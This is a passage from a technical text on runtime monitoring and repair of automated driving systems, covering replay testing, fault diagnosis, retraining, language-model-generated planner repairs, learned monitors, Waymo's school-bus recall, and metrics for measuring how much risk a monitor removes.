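A recording contains other road users' responses to the old software. Suppose an engineer raises the planner's braking from 2 to 4 metres per second squared. After three seconds, the replayed car is 9 metres behind its recorded position. If a tailgater was 8 metres behind the car in the recording, it still follows its recorded path in the replay and hits the car. The simulator reports a crash that a real driver might have avoided by braking.

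Replay can also make a remedy look too good. Suppose a pedestrian waited at the kerb because the car was not slowing down. In the replay, the new software slows the car early and the pedestrian still waits. On a real street, she might think the car was yielding and step out.

The sensor data have a similar problem. Camera images show the road from the car's recorded position, so perception receives the wrong view once the replayed car is several metres away. The engineer then needs a simulator to generate new images, and has to check whether perception handles them as it would real ones.

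Even the "correct prediction" is correct only if other road users don't react to what the car does. Wang and colleagues took it from the paths the other vehicles drove in the original run. This works in their simulations because those vehicles follow fixed waypoints whatever the car does. On a road, the van's driver might respond to earlier braking, and the recorded path would no longer be the right prediction. The 89% success rates are therefore probably easier to reach in this simulator than in traffic that reacts.

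Replay gives good evidence until the new software first acts differently from the old, and the evidence gets weaker the longer the replay continues. From that point, engineers can simulate drivers who react to the new behaviour, such as followers who brake after 0.7 seconds, after 1.5 seconds or not at all. If a fix works only with the quickest follower, it has moved the danger from the van to the car behind.

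### Four diagnoses

The swaps locate a fault in a component, but a violation can also have causes that no swap reveals:

| Diagnosis | Example with the van | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty component | Prediction expects a slowing van to keep its speed | Correct or retrain the component |
| Faulty interaction between sound components | The planner requests firm braking, and a comfort function smooths it as designed | Change the interface or decide which function has priority |
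| Faulty or incomplete requirement | The formula makes no exception for a traffic jam | Rewrite the formula and rerun it on old traces |
| Faulty monitor | The monitor drops the sample in which the gap was long enough | Repair the monitor and recheck its earlier verdicts |

The distinction matters because changing the wrong part can make the car drive worse. If the formula is too strict for traffic jams and engineers change the planner to satisfy it, the car will leave large gaps in dense traffic and more vehicles will cut in.

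#### A missing absolute value and a tight curve

Schallau, Schmid and colleagues, in *Post-hoc Scenario-based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, found a faulty component and an incomplete requirement in the same recording. Three one-tenth-scale model cars drove 30 laps in about eight minutes as a platoon, each following the one ahead using radio messages. The researchers checked the recording afterwards, so they did not need to install a monitor in the cars. Their program divided the drive into phases of acceleration and braking and labelled each phase by the car's position on the track, speed, steering and distance to the car ahead. It then evaluated requirements written in temporal logic. Using the labels, the researchers could see in which situations the violations clustered.

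Under one requirement, adapted from a European standard, a car must send a new message whenever its speed has changed by more than 0.05 metres per second since the last one. The cars violated this requirement 126 times because of a previously unknown bug. The controller tested whether v − v₀ was large enough, where v₀ is the speed in the last message, instead of testing |v − v₀|. When a car slowed from 3.0 to 2.9 metres per second, the difference was −0.1, so the controller did not trigger a message.

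The fix is one function call. It is less clear how much harm the bug did, because another rule requires a message every 0.4 metres. A car travelling at 3 metres per second covers that distance in 0.13 seconds, so the car behind would usually have learned of the braking only slightly late.

The cars exceeded the braking limit of 3 metres per second squared 64 times, mostly in the tight curve or just before it. They entered the curve too fast and braked hard to stay on the track. In three cases the last car lost its connection to the one ahead and nearly left the track by cutting across the curve. Schallau and colleagues found that each car copied its predecessor's path without adjusting to the shape of the track. This is a shortfall in the ODD, since the controller was not suited to a curve its designers intended it to drive. The designers could require each car to choose a safe speed for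 the curve ahead, or exclude such curves from the ODD.

The study demonstrates diagnosis well but does not report testing either repair. A motion-capture system gave the cars very accurate positions, which made the trace much easier to trust than one recorded on a road would be.

#### Two features that work and still clash

If every component already does what its designers specified, replacing components' outputs with correct ones cannot reveal a faulty interaction. In *Runtime Monitoring for Safety of Intelligent Vehicles*, Watanabe, Kang and colleagues (2018) studied such a case at a Toyota research centre, simulating two driver-assistance features.

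Their pile-up mitigation system acts when another vehicle is about to hit a standing car from behind. It applies the brakes so that the impact won't push the car into the intersection, but releases them if the driver presses the accelerator to escape. Their false-start prevention system treats an abrupt press of the accelerator in a standing or slow car as a mistake and limits the engine's output.

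In the simulated scenario, a vehicle approaches from behind and the driver floors the accelerator. The first system releases the brakes, but the second limits the requested engine power to 20% or less, so the car barely moves and the driver cannot get away.

The researchers had given each feature a contract in STL. A contract consists of a guarantee, which the feature must fulfil, and an assumption about everything around it. Somewhat simplified, the pile-up system's assumption was:

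speed is low ∧ no brake request → F_[0,T] ( brake torque = 0 ∧ engine torque follows the pedal )

Here T is a fixed time limit. Breach, a tool that turns STL formulas into monitors, computed the robustness of this assumption during the simulation. The robustness fell below zero as soon as the false-start system overrode the driver. With that system switched off, the monitor reported no violation. A monitor that checked only each feature's guarantee could have missed the problem, because the false-start system was working as intended.

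Watanabe and colleagues imagine that the false-start system arrives as a download after the car has been sold. The monitor could then disable the new feature and notify the manufacturer, which would send an update. A possible permanent fix is to let an abrupt pedal press through whenever a rear collision is imminent. This needs a new priority rule that neither feature's programmers could have written alone.

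The researchers built the scenario around a conflict they already had in mind, so the study does not show how many unforeseen conflicts such contracts would catch. The monitor also exposed coding errors in their own model of the pile-up system, which went beyond its original purpose. The added computing and training time was moderate. Simulating 30 seconds took 1.87 seconds of computing time instead of 0.42, and an automotive engineer on the team needed about six weeks to become comfortable with STL.

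#### Listening from outside

A supplier may not give the car manufacturer its source code, which rules out most swaps. Kane, Fuhrman and Koopman (2014), in *Monitor Based Oracles for Cyber-Physical System Testing*, faced this problem on an automotive development platform. Their external monitor only read messages the components already exchanged over the vehicle's network. They used it with a simulator containing real vehicle hardware and on logs from a prototype vehicle, and it detected violations of high-level requirements. A passive monitor like this sends no commands, so it cannot disturb the vehicle.

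The arrangement makes the fourth diagnosis, a faulty monitor, more likely. Kane and colleagues had to infer the system's intended behaviour from the few values they could read. Values could also jump when the system changed mode, so the monitor needed time to warm up again. If a cruise control switches from following a lorry 60 metres ahead to a van 35 metres ahead, the measured gap instantly shrinks by 25 metres. A monitor that treats both values as the distance to one vehicle will report an impossible closing speed.

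### Retraining on counterexamples

If the diagnosis is a bug in ordinary code, a programmer can edit the faulty line. A learned prediction component has no line to edit for a rule such as "vans keep their speed", so engineers change its training data using counterexamples, which are recorded or simulated cases that violate the requirement.

For the van, engineers label the record with the path the van actually took. Training on one example would have little effect on the network, so they create variants with other speeds, distances, road layouts and vehicles. They then add the variants to the old training data, retrain the network and test it on examples of slowing vans that were not used in training.

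The share of new variants in the training data has to be chosen carefully. If the old data contain a million examples, 500 variants make up 0.05% of the total and may have almost no effect. Repeating each variant 100 times raises their share to nearly 5%, but the network may then predict that every van near an exit will slow down, making the car brake needlessly behind vans that drive on. Training on the new cases alone is riskier, because the network can get worse at handling situations that are no longer in its training data.

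Engineers must also keep all variants of one event together, in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the network can pass the test by recognising the original van. They also have to test the whole car, since a lower average prediction error doesn't guarantee that the car will start braking earlier.

### Letting a language model write the repair

*FixDrive* automates the step from a recorded violation to a fix, without retraining. It computes robustness along a recorded Apollo drive and picks out the moment of the violation and the earlier point at which robustness first fell to a chosen threshold. It sends pictures of both moments, with the broken rule in ordinary words, to the language model GPT-4 Turbo. The model returns short rules, written in a restricted language, that adjust the settings of Apollo's planner. For example, after a crash in which Apollo failed to yield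 to a vehicle going straight on, one rule set a following distance of 10 metres and a yielding distance of 15 metres whenever a vehicle ahead was closer than 10 metres. An engineer can read such a rule and object to it, which is hardly possible with a change to millions of network weights.

The experiments covered eight simulated scenarios in which Apollo usually or always failed. The share of proposed repairs that worked ranged from 15%, for a car stuck behind a stationary vehicle, to 100% for two simpler faults. The working repairs then succeeded in every run, but this is limited evidence of their effectiveness because a repair counted as working only if it had already prevented the violation in the same scenario.

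Whether a repair worked depended heavily on the choice of the earlier moment. In the failure-to-yield case, only a threshold of 15 produced a working repair. With thresholds below 10, the car was already in the other vehicle's way in the earlier picture, and with a threshold of 20 it hadn't begun to turn.

A better test of side effects used 269 of Apollo's official scenarios, which cover ordinary city driving. With the repairs, the car finished 253 scenarios, including all 244 it had finished before, and had eight accidents instead of nine. But its peak acceleration rose by an average of 11% to 22%, depending on the map, and its estimated energy use rose by a third on one of the three maps. The energy figures are rough at best, because the published formula gives zero for any trip that begins and ends at a standstill.

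These results suggest that the repairs do little harm in city driving. They don't establish that a repair prevents failures similar to the one it was based on. Average speeds were also below 5 metres per second. A following distance of 10 metres is reasonable at that speed, but a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers it in a third of a second.

Each repair took less than 15 minutes of computing and cost about $0.08. At that price, a company can generate dozens of candidate repairs for each record, but finding out which are safe costs more.

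### Testing and releasing the change

Whether a person or a program wrote the repair, the new version has to pass the record that prompted it, variants of that record, and the archive of older cases. For the archive, the engineers compare robustness before and after the change as well as counting passes, because an old merge that used to end with a margin of 8 metres may now pass with only half a metre. They also recheck the other requirements, especially those for braking and for the traffic behind.

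Simulation cannot establish how people will respond to the new behaviour, so a cautious company releases the version to a few cars first. Suppose the old version recovered late in 5 of every 1,000 cut-ins. By the 3/r rule, 600 cut-ins without a late recovery would show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen. A fleet that meets 40 cut-ins per 1,000 km would need to drive about 15,000 km to encounter that many. Even if the change has cut the rate to 1 in 1,000, the chance of no late recoveries in 600 cut-ins is only 55%, so the company should not abandon the change because of one late recovery.

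The formula and its thresholds must stay the same during the comparison. If the company relaxes the time limit from three seconds to four in the same release, violations will fall even if the car drives as before. A company that also wants to correct the formula should run both versions of it on both versions of the software. Monitoring continues after the full release because an update can still prove inadequate on the road, as Waymo's update for stopped school buses did.

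### When the monitor needs the repair

An archive of violations omits any that the monitor missed. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) therefore use the monitor's errors to choose which situations to simulate next. They tested the method on Apollo in CARLA, with highway cut-ins and an intersection where the car has no protected right of way.

The monitor is a small neural network, not a temporal-logic formula. It reads the messages from perception, prediction, planning and control twenty times a second, and uses the last five sets to compute a score between 0 and 1 for the risk of a collision within three seconds. One evaluation takes 2.49 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

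In simulation the outcome is known, so each moment, or frame, gets a label y of 1 if a collision followed within three seconds and 0 if not. The monitor's error on a scenario with n frames is the average difference between its scores ŷ and the labels:

f = (1/n) Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|

Suppose a drive has 400 frames, the last 60 of which precede a crash, and the monitor gives each safe frame a danger score of 0.05. If it gives each dangerous frame 0.9, its average error is about 0.06. If it gives them only 0.1, the average error is about 0.18, and the scenario has revealed a danger that the monitor fails to detect.

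The search then picks an earlier scenario at random and checks the errors in similar ones. If those errors are high or vary widely, it is likely to change the scenario only slightly, for example by letting a vehicle cut in a little sooner. Otherwise it is more likely to try an entirely new scenario. After every 20 new scenarios, the monitor retrains on all the data, and the search recalculates the errors. An ordinary search for crashes would keep returning to collisions that the monitor already predicts well.

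The table compares recall, the share of pre-collision frames that a monitor flags, with alarm thresholds set for a false-positive rate of 5%:

| Monitor | Highway | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing method | 11.1% | 35.0% |
| EvoEye before the search | 48.9% | 64.8% |
| EvoEye after six hours of search | 56.4% | 75.0% |

The monitor's design and initial training produced the largest gain, 37.8 percentage points on the highway, before any search for blind spots. At this stage, the monitor flagged all 25 highway crashes and 98 of the 99 intersection crashes, with median warning times of 4.2 and 2.8 seconds respectively. Time to collision, the simple indicator, gave a median warning time of 1.1 seconds at the intersection.

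The false alarms are a serious weakness. At 20 evaluations a second, a 5% false-positive rate allows an average of one false alarm per second of safe driving. If one flagged frame counts as an alarm, the published precision implies that the monitor raised alarms in about 42 of the 50 highway drives that ended safely. Requiring three flagged frames in a row reduces this only to about 39. The long warning time on the highway is also somewhat suspect. The monitor learned to predict collisions three seconds ahead, so at least half of its first warnings there came on frames labelled safe. A car that braked hard at each of these alarms would be unusable, but the alarms might be good enough to trigger a recording.

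To evaluate the search, Cheng and colleagues collected the dangerous frames that the initial monitor had missed, along with the safe frames from the same drives. They scored the retrained monitors by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are justified. EvoEye scored up to 13.2 points higher than the best alternative, with 25.7 against 12.5 on the highway at a 1% false-positive rate. The alternatives were also given six hours, but they chose scenarios at random or searched for crashes, and they lowered the monitor's recall on the full highway test. EvoEye's monitor still missed most of the dangerous frames in the collected set, detecting 31% of them on the highway and 48% at the intersection at a 5% false-positive rate.

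The same search barely helped a weaker learned monitor. A temporal-logic monitor uses a fixed formula and cannot learn from new scenarios, but engineers could use a similar search to find drives in which it gives no warning before a crash, and then revise the formula by hand.

The search improves the monitor but does not change Apollo, the driving system it monitors. Apollo crashed in 25 of the 75 highway test drives and 99 of the 132 at the intersection, and nothing in the experiment acted on the warnings. To prevent those crashes, engineers would have to make the warnings trigger an intervention or use the new scenarios to fix Apollo.

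## A case from public roads: Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses

Public filings on how Waymo's robotaxis behave around stopped school buses make it possible to follow one repair from the first known event to the disputes about whether it worked. Neither the filings nor the news reports say that Waymo uses temporal-logic monitors, so the formula below is an illustration and not the company's own:

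G( stopped for a bus ∧ signals on → (stationary W signals off) )

The signals are the bus's flashing red lights and its stop arms, which are stop signs that swing out from its side while children get on or off. W is the weak until operator, which does not require the signals ever to turn off, so a car waiting behind a bus with a jammed stop arm still complies. In effect, the formula forbids the car to start moving while the signals are on.

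### The first repair

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account of the fault. It began with a software release of 20 August 2025, deployed broadly in mid-September, that changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. The cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the path while the school bus's stop arm was still out.

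The filing does not state whether the new predictions were less accurate than the old ones. The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the release, so the fault looks like a bad interaction between two components. It was also a conflict between two rules, in which the software put clearing the way ahead of staying stopped for the bus. The fix reversed that order.

On 22 September, Waymo's field monitoring found a car that had slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then gone ahead before the stop arm retracted. Waymo later determined that this was the first known event of its kind. In October, engineers investigated a rise in the rate at which cars were passing stopped school buses and found the cause. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to release the fix outside the normal schedule, and the company installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The last car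 got the fix eight weeks after the first known event. At two million miles a week, the figure NHTSA gave that October, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time.

Waymo's safety board then decided on 2 December to issue a recall. The company filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo knew of no collisions caused by the fault, but attributed 12 traffic citations to it, all between 25 September and 14 November.

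Waymo was under outside pressure throughout. NHTSA opened a federal investigation on 17 October after a media report from Atlanta (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). A Waymo car had come out of a side street, stopped, and then driven round the front of a bus and along its left side while students were getting off. This happened on 22 September, the same date as the event that field monitoring found, but neither document states whether the two are the same event. In an email of 24 November, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office asked whether Waymo had a suitable fix and whether it planned a recall. NHTSA formally demanded data on 3 December in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

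*The Waymo School Bus Problem*, a critique by Koopman, a long-standing researcher on automated-vehicle safety, concludes that Waymo reacted only once public pressure started. The dates do not settle this, because Waymo's filing places the engineers' analysis in October without giving a day. The analysis could have begun before or after the federal investigation.

### Violations after the repair

The most persistent outside observer was the Austin Independent School District in Texas, which has had cameras on all its buses since 2016 to catch drivers who ignore the stop arms, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. On 20 November 2025 the district's lawyers sent Waymo a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, that listed violations. In one, a car passed a bus moments after a student had crossed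 in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

That letter came three days after the last car received the fix. The district then recorded another violation on 1 December. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* reports that the district's police chief said the violation showed that the programming changes had not resolved the problem.

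The best-documented later event took place on 12 January 2026, at about eight in the morning, in clear, dry weather. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A school bus had stopped on an undivided road with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

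The car sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited for an answer, a fourth driver passed the bus. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and the driver behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

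On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall fixed the defect, covering 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA says most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post reviewing the filing. The query, which is not a finding that the fix failed, will examine both the fix and the causes of the later incidents.

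Waymo replied that it had significantly improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. It also said it would answer the agency's questions and welcomed a discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*.

### Nineteen violations, and when they happened

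News reports on the query often quote the number 19. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, gives NHTSA's statement that most incidents followed the fix and then, without dates, the 19 violations in Austin. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) does much the same. A reader could easily conclude that all 19 came after the fix. The district's own records show otherwise:

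| Date of the count | Violations in Austin so far | What else is known |
|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | 12 | The district writes to Waymo on 29 October |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | Five came after a letter from Waymo dated 5 November; the latest was on 14 November |
| Mid-January 2026 | 24 | The later ones include 1 December and 12 January |

In the letter of 5 November, Waymo told the district that it had made software updates. Installation had just begun and took until 17 November, so the five violations after the letter happened during the rollout, and none of the 19 violations happened after it was complete. The public documents do not show whether the cars in those five violations had the new software.

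The January total comes from School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Education Week (2026) reports 23 for about the same time. By either count, only four or five known violations in Austin came after the rollout was complete.

This fits poorly with NHTSA's "majority" unless the agency has many other cases. If it counted all 24 Austin cases, 19 of them from before the cut-off, a majority after the cut-off would require at least 20 cases, of which at least 15 are missing from the district's January total. Those 15 or more could be later events, events in other cities, or events that only Waymo knew about. But the agency may have counted differently. Its filing lists only eight citations from Austin and keeps Waymo's own reports and the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny points out. Atlanta's schools recorded six more violations, which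 the news reports do not date either.

Waymo's 12 citations are a separate count that matches the October figure by coincidence. They include only events that the company attributed to the priority-vehicle fault, so they exclude at least seven of the district's 19 violations, either because no citation followed or because Waymo saw another cause.

Waymo had made only one repair by the time of the December recall. According to its filing with NHTSA, the recall covered the software that the cars had already received in November. Koopman counts the November update and the recall as two failed attempts, and the district also spoke of an update and a recall.

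### No rate without encounters

Koopman tries to compare the robotaxis with human drivers. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin and 24 violations, or 12 per 100 cars. The district had issued over 7,000 violations to all drivers in an area of roughly 700,000 people, a rate he puts at about 1%. He also quotes an assistant police chief in Austin, who conceded that Waymo's violations seem like "a small drop in the bucket" but said that about 98% of those who got one violation that semester did not get a second.

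The comparison is rough because a robotaxi is on the road for much of the day, while most private cars are parked. If a robotaxi meets twelve times as many stopped school buses as a private car, the difference disappears. Waymo's small share of the total also does not show that its cars drive well, because a fleet of 200 cars would account for a small share of all violations even if it drove badly.

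A fair comparison with human drivers requires the number of times the cars met a school bus with active signals. Twenty-four violations would be one in 100 if there were 2,400 such encounters, and one in 1,000 if there were 24,000. Waymo is in the best position to count them, at least when the car recognises the bus. Before deciding on the recall, its safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses, but the recall report gives neither that rate nor Waymo's own.

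It is also hard to tell from the counts whether the fix helped at first. The district's letter gave an average of 1.5 violations a week. About eight weeks passed between the complete rollout and the January total, perhaps three of them holidays. At the old rate, there would have been about eight violations in the remaining five school weeks or slightly more. The district recorded about five. If violations occur independently, a fleet that had not improved would have five or fewer about 19% of the time.

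Waymo's statement about citations could be much stronger evidence. There were roughly 20 school weeks between March and November. If violations had continued at an average of even one a week and each had led to a citation, the chance of no citations in 20 weeks would be about two in a billion. But a citation requires somebody to record the car and send the ticket. The 22 September event, for example, led to no citation. Many buses in other cities may have no cameras, and Waymo may have changed where or when its cars drive. The company's statement and NHTSA's can both be true if most of the later incidents happened before March or did not lead to a citation.

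### What a monitor would have reported

On 12 January, the formula's result would have depended on where the monitor got its value for "signals on". A monitor that used the assistant's answer would have set the value to false before the car moved and reported no violation. The cameras on the bus recorded the violation because they depended on neither the car's software nor Waymo's staff. This is the selection bias described earlier, but here the wrong value came from a person who was supposed to correct the software.

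The reported events had at least three different explanations, and some of the videos suggest a fourth:

| What happened | "Signals on" in the car's data | Verdict of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| The car moved off to avoid blocking a priority vehicle | probably true | violated |
| A remote assistant answered "No" | false, if the answer replaced the car's estimate | satisfied |
| The lights and stop arm could not be seen from the car | false | satisfied |
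| The car passed the first stop arm, then braked beside the bus | possibly true too late | satisfied, if the car then stayed put |

The third row is Waymo's explanation for the event in Atlanta, as NewsNation reports it. The company said the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and the car kept a safe distance from the children. The fourth row describes videos from Austin, which don't show why the cars braked late.

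The monitor would have reported a violation only in the first row. A version that can intervene could also have kept the brakes on in that case, because the software had detected the signals and moved the car anyway. In the fourth row, the formula is at fault because it applies only to a car that has already stopped. Texas law requires drivers to stop as well as to remain stopped, so the monitor needs a second rule, for example G(signals on → ¬ passing the bus). That rule still fails if the car detects the signals too late.

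Koopman makes a related objection to the recall report. He argues that cars setting off again cannot explain the many videos in which the cars did not visibly stop or even slow down. He is right about those videos, but in its filing Waymo gives this explanation for only 12 citations, and it says that the November software contained other improvements for school buses. An engineer who treated all the events as one fault could have confirmed that the priority-vehicle fix worked while cars kept passing stopped buses.

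The simplest way to guard against a mistake like the remote assistant's is to keep the car's own estimate alongside the human answer. The car had stopped and asked about the signals, so its software presumably had some evidence that they were on. A monitor could report when the estimate and the answer disagree, and the car could remain stopped until a second person had checked the signals. The record of the event also has to include the question and the answer.

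Koopman suggests treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading. The rule then becomes "stay stopped until the bus moves off", and the car has to recognise only the bus. This would have prevented the violation on 12 January, provided nobody overrode the rule. It would also hold a car behind an empty bus that had parked for the afternoon. Somebody would then have to release the car, and could again be wrong. But if the car requested help only after several minutes, it would make far fewer requests while children were boarding.

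### Keeping the cars away from the problem

Until a fix works, a company can exclude the difficult situation from the ODD. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, just over eight hours a day. Waymo refused, saying it believed its software fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

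Waymo also pointed to its low overall rate of injuries to pedestrians. Koopman replies that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful human driver in each situation, and that Waymo should have excluded school-bus loading from the ODD early on. This is persuasive for a rule this clear, since a good average can hide poor behaviour around buses. But an eight-hour restriction is blunt, because the buses stop at known places and times, and avoiding those streets at those times would have reduced service much less.

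In 2026 Waymo did accept limits of this kind for other faults:

| Recall | Vehicles | Limit on operation | State of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads, May | 3,791 | Tighter weather limits and changed maps, in all cars by 20 April | In development when Waymo filed |
| Freeway construction zones, June | 3,871 | Restricted freeway driving | In development when Waymo filed; similar events in the autumn |
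| Closed freeway lanes, November | 4,488 | No freeway driving | In development |
| Police hand signals, November | 4,488 | None reported | Software fix made before Waymo filed |

In both the flooding fault and the school bus fault, the car responded to the hazard and then went ahead anyway. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) describes cars that slowed for standing water on faster roads and then drove into it. A weather limit prevents most such encounters without changing how the car handles water. Because the limit depends on the forecast and the map, a car could still drive into water from a burst main on a dry day.

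NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) reports that Waymo restricted freeway driving in June and promised software that would detect construction zones and keep its cars out. Waymo gradually lifted the restriction from late July, and incidents with closed lanes followed. Citing the new recall documents, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. California's motor vehicle department cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones as the reason for its freeway ban.

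The recurrence may have a cause other than the June fault. A car can enter a closed lane because it fails to detect the cones, its map is out of date, or it follows another vehicle in. As with the buses, engineers need to sort the eleven incidents by cause before they can judge whether the earlier repair worked.

The recall over police hand signals concerned cars that did not stay stopped when an officer told them to. Police in Austin had described a similar problem a year earlier. In November 2025, a lieutenant who led regular meetings with Waymo said officers had seen its cars ignore their directions when the light was green, according to NewsNation. Waymo said at the time that it had made progress in understanding gestures. The reports do not show whether the two problems had the same cause, but the police had told the company about the behaviour long before the recall.

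## Measuring how much risk a monitor removes

The comparison of alarm thresholds for 10,000 merges took the numbers of missed hazards and false alarms as given. Engineers have to measure these numbers for a real monitor, and the results depend on which car they test and where they test it.

### Five measures

Each situation in a test belongs to one of four groups. Let D be the number of hazards that the monitor detects and defuses, M the number that it misses or reacts to too late, F the number of safe situations in which it raises an alarm, and Q the number in which it stays quiet. Their total is n. With the 10-metre threshold in the merge example, D was 90, M was 10, F was 99 and Q was 9,801.

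| Measure | Formula | Merge example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | D / (D + M) | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | F / (F + Q) | 1% |
| Safety gain | D / n | 0.9% |
| Residual hazard | M / n | 0.1% |
| Availability cost | F / n | 0.99% |

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to 1%, the share of merges that would be dangerous without a monitor. Availability cost is the share of all merges that the monitor disturbs unnecessarily.

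These formulas count every hazard as equally bad. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, give more general definitions of the last three measures. They assign each situation a safety score and a mission score, which measures progress towards the destination, and average over the whole operational design domain:

- Safety gain is the safety score with the monitor minus the score without it.
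- Residual hazard is the safety score with perfect perception minus the score with the monitor.
- Availability cost is the mission score without the monitor minus the score with it.

Such scores can give an undetected pedestrian on the pavement less weight than one in the lane. The safety gain can be negative, for instance if needless braking causes more harm than the monitor prevents.

D is the hardest number to obtain. When a car brakes and no crash follows, an observer on the road cannot tell whether it would have crashed without braking. Researchers therefore use labelled data, where they know the right answer, or simulations that they can run twice.

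### An example from aviation

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, used labelled data to measure three monitors for aircraft rather than cars. A neural network must find the runway in images taken during landing, and each monitor can reject an image. One monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle lie within the specified approach. Another checks whether the image's brightness, saturation and similar properties are typical of the training images. The third compares the network's internal values with those it produced when it was right.

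The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, and the network made an error on 20.2% of the images. The last two columns below follow from the published figures. The random monitor rejects the same share of images as the real one but picks them by chance.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Coverage | Safety gain of a random monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
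| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | | |
| Approach limits | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 23% | 4.1% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 20% | 3.9% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 20% | 2.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 48% | 8.2% |

Together the monitors roughly halved the residual hazard, but they also needlessly rejected 31.1% of all images. On these images, the first two monitors were hardly better than chance. This result slightly understates the performance of the monitor that checks the approach, because it is supposed to reject images from outside the approved conditions even if the network would have processed them correctly. Dario and colleagues consider the availability too low for safety-critical use.

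A monitor can also achieve a low residual hazard by rejecting too many inputs. When the researchers added mild noise to the images, the monitor of image properties reduced the residual hazard from 31.9% to zero by rejecting practically every image. Residual hazard should therefore be reported together with availability cost.

The monitor of internal values had a coverage of 20% on the ordinary images but only 6% under the heaviest noise, although neither the monitor nor the network had changed. Guerin and colleagues warn that their measures are valid only for the model and operating domain tested.

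### The tempting multiplication

It seems natural to calculate the accident rate of a monitored car like this:

accident rate = rate of hazardous situations × (1 − coverage)

Engineers can measure the two factors separately, which reduces the driving they need. Suppose a company wants to show that its cars have fewer than one accident per 10 million km. By the 3/r rule, that takes 30 million km without an accident. The company could instead drive 300,000 km without a hazard, which bounds the hazard rate at one per 100,000 km, and then test the monitor on 300 simulated hazards. If the monitor prevents an accident in all of them, the same rule bounds its miss rate at 1%. Multiplying the two bounds gives one accident per 10 million km, with a hundredth of the driving.

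It seems the company could also keep the 1% figure when it retrains the driving software, and would only have to measure the new hazard rate.

The calculation fails because coverage is an average over different kinds of hazard, and the driving software determines how often each kind occurs. Suppose a monitor reliably catches late braking behind other vehicles but misses cyclists who approach from the side. Before retraining, the software brakes too late nine times per million kilometres and fails to yield to a cyclist once. Retraining could remove six cases of late braking and leave the cyclist case unchanged. It could instead remove seven cases of late braking but add a second failure to yield to a cyclist.

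| Driving software | Hazards | Defused | Accidents | Coverage | Accidents predicted from 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 1.0 |
| Six cases of late braking removed | 4 | 3 | 1 | 75% | 0.4 |
| Seven removed, one cyclist conflict added | 4 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 0.4 |

In the second row, retraining has removed only hazards that the monitor already handled, so the number of accidents stays the same. The monitor is not at fault for the lower coverage, and passengers experience fewer emergency stops. In the third row, the new driving software is safer on its own, with four hazards instead of ten, but the monitored car has twice as many accidents as before. A company that kept using the old coverage figure would expect 0.4 accidents and get two.

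### A better driver with a less effective monitor

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) looked for this effect in the driving simulator CARLA. The controller was a single neural network that learned to drive by trial and error, saved at five stages of training, here called C1 to C5. The monitor was a separate program without machine learning. It used a lidar sensor, which the controller did not have, to track objects from one measurement to the next, and it triggered emergency braking when something ahead came too close for the car's speed.

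Each controller drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes with four levels of traffic and four random seeds. The lowest level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles on the map, and the others doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. A run ended when the car crashed or reached its destination.

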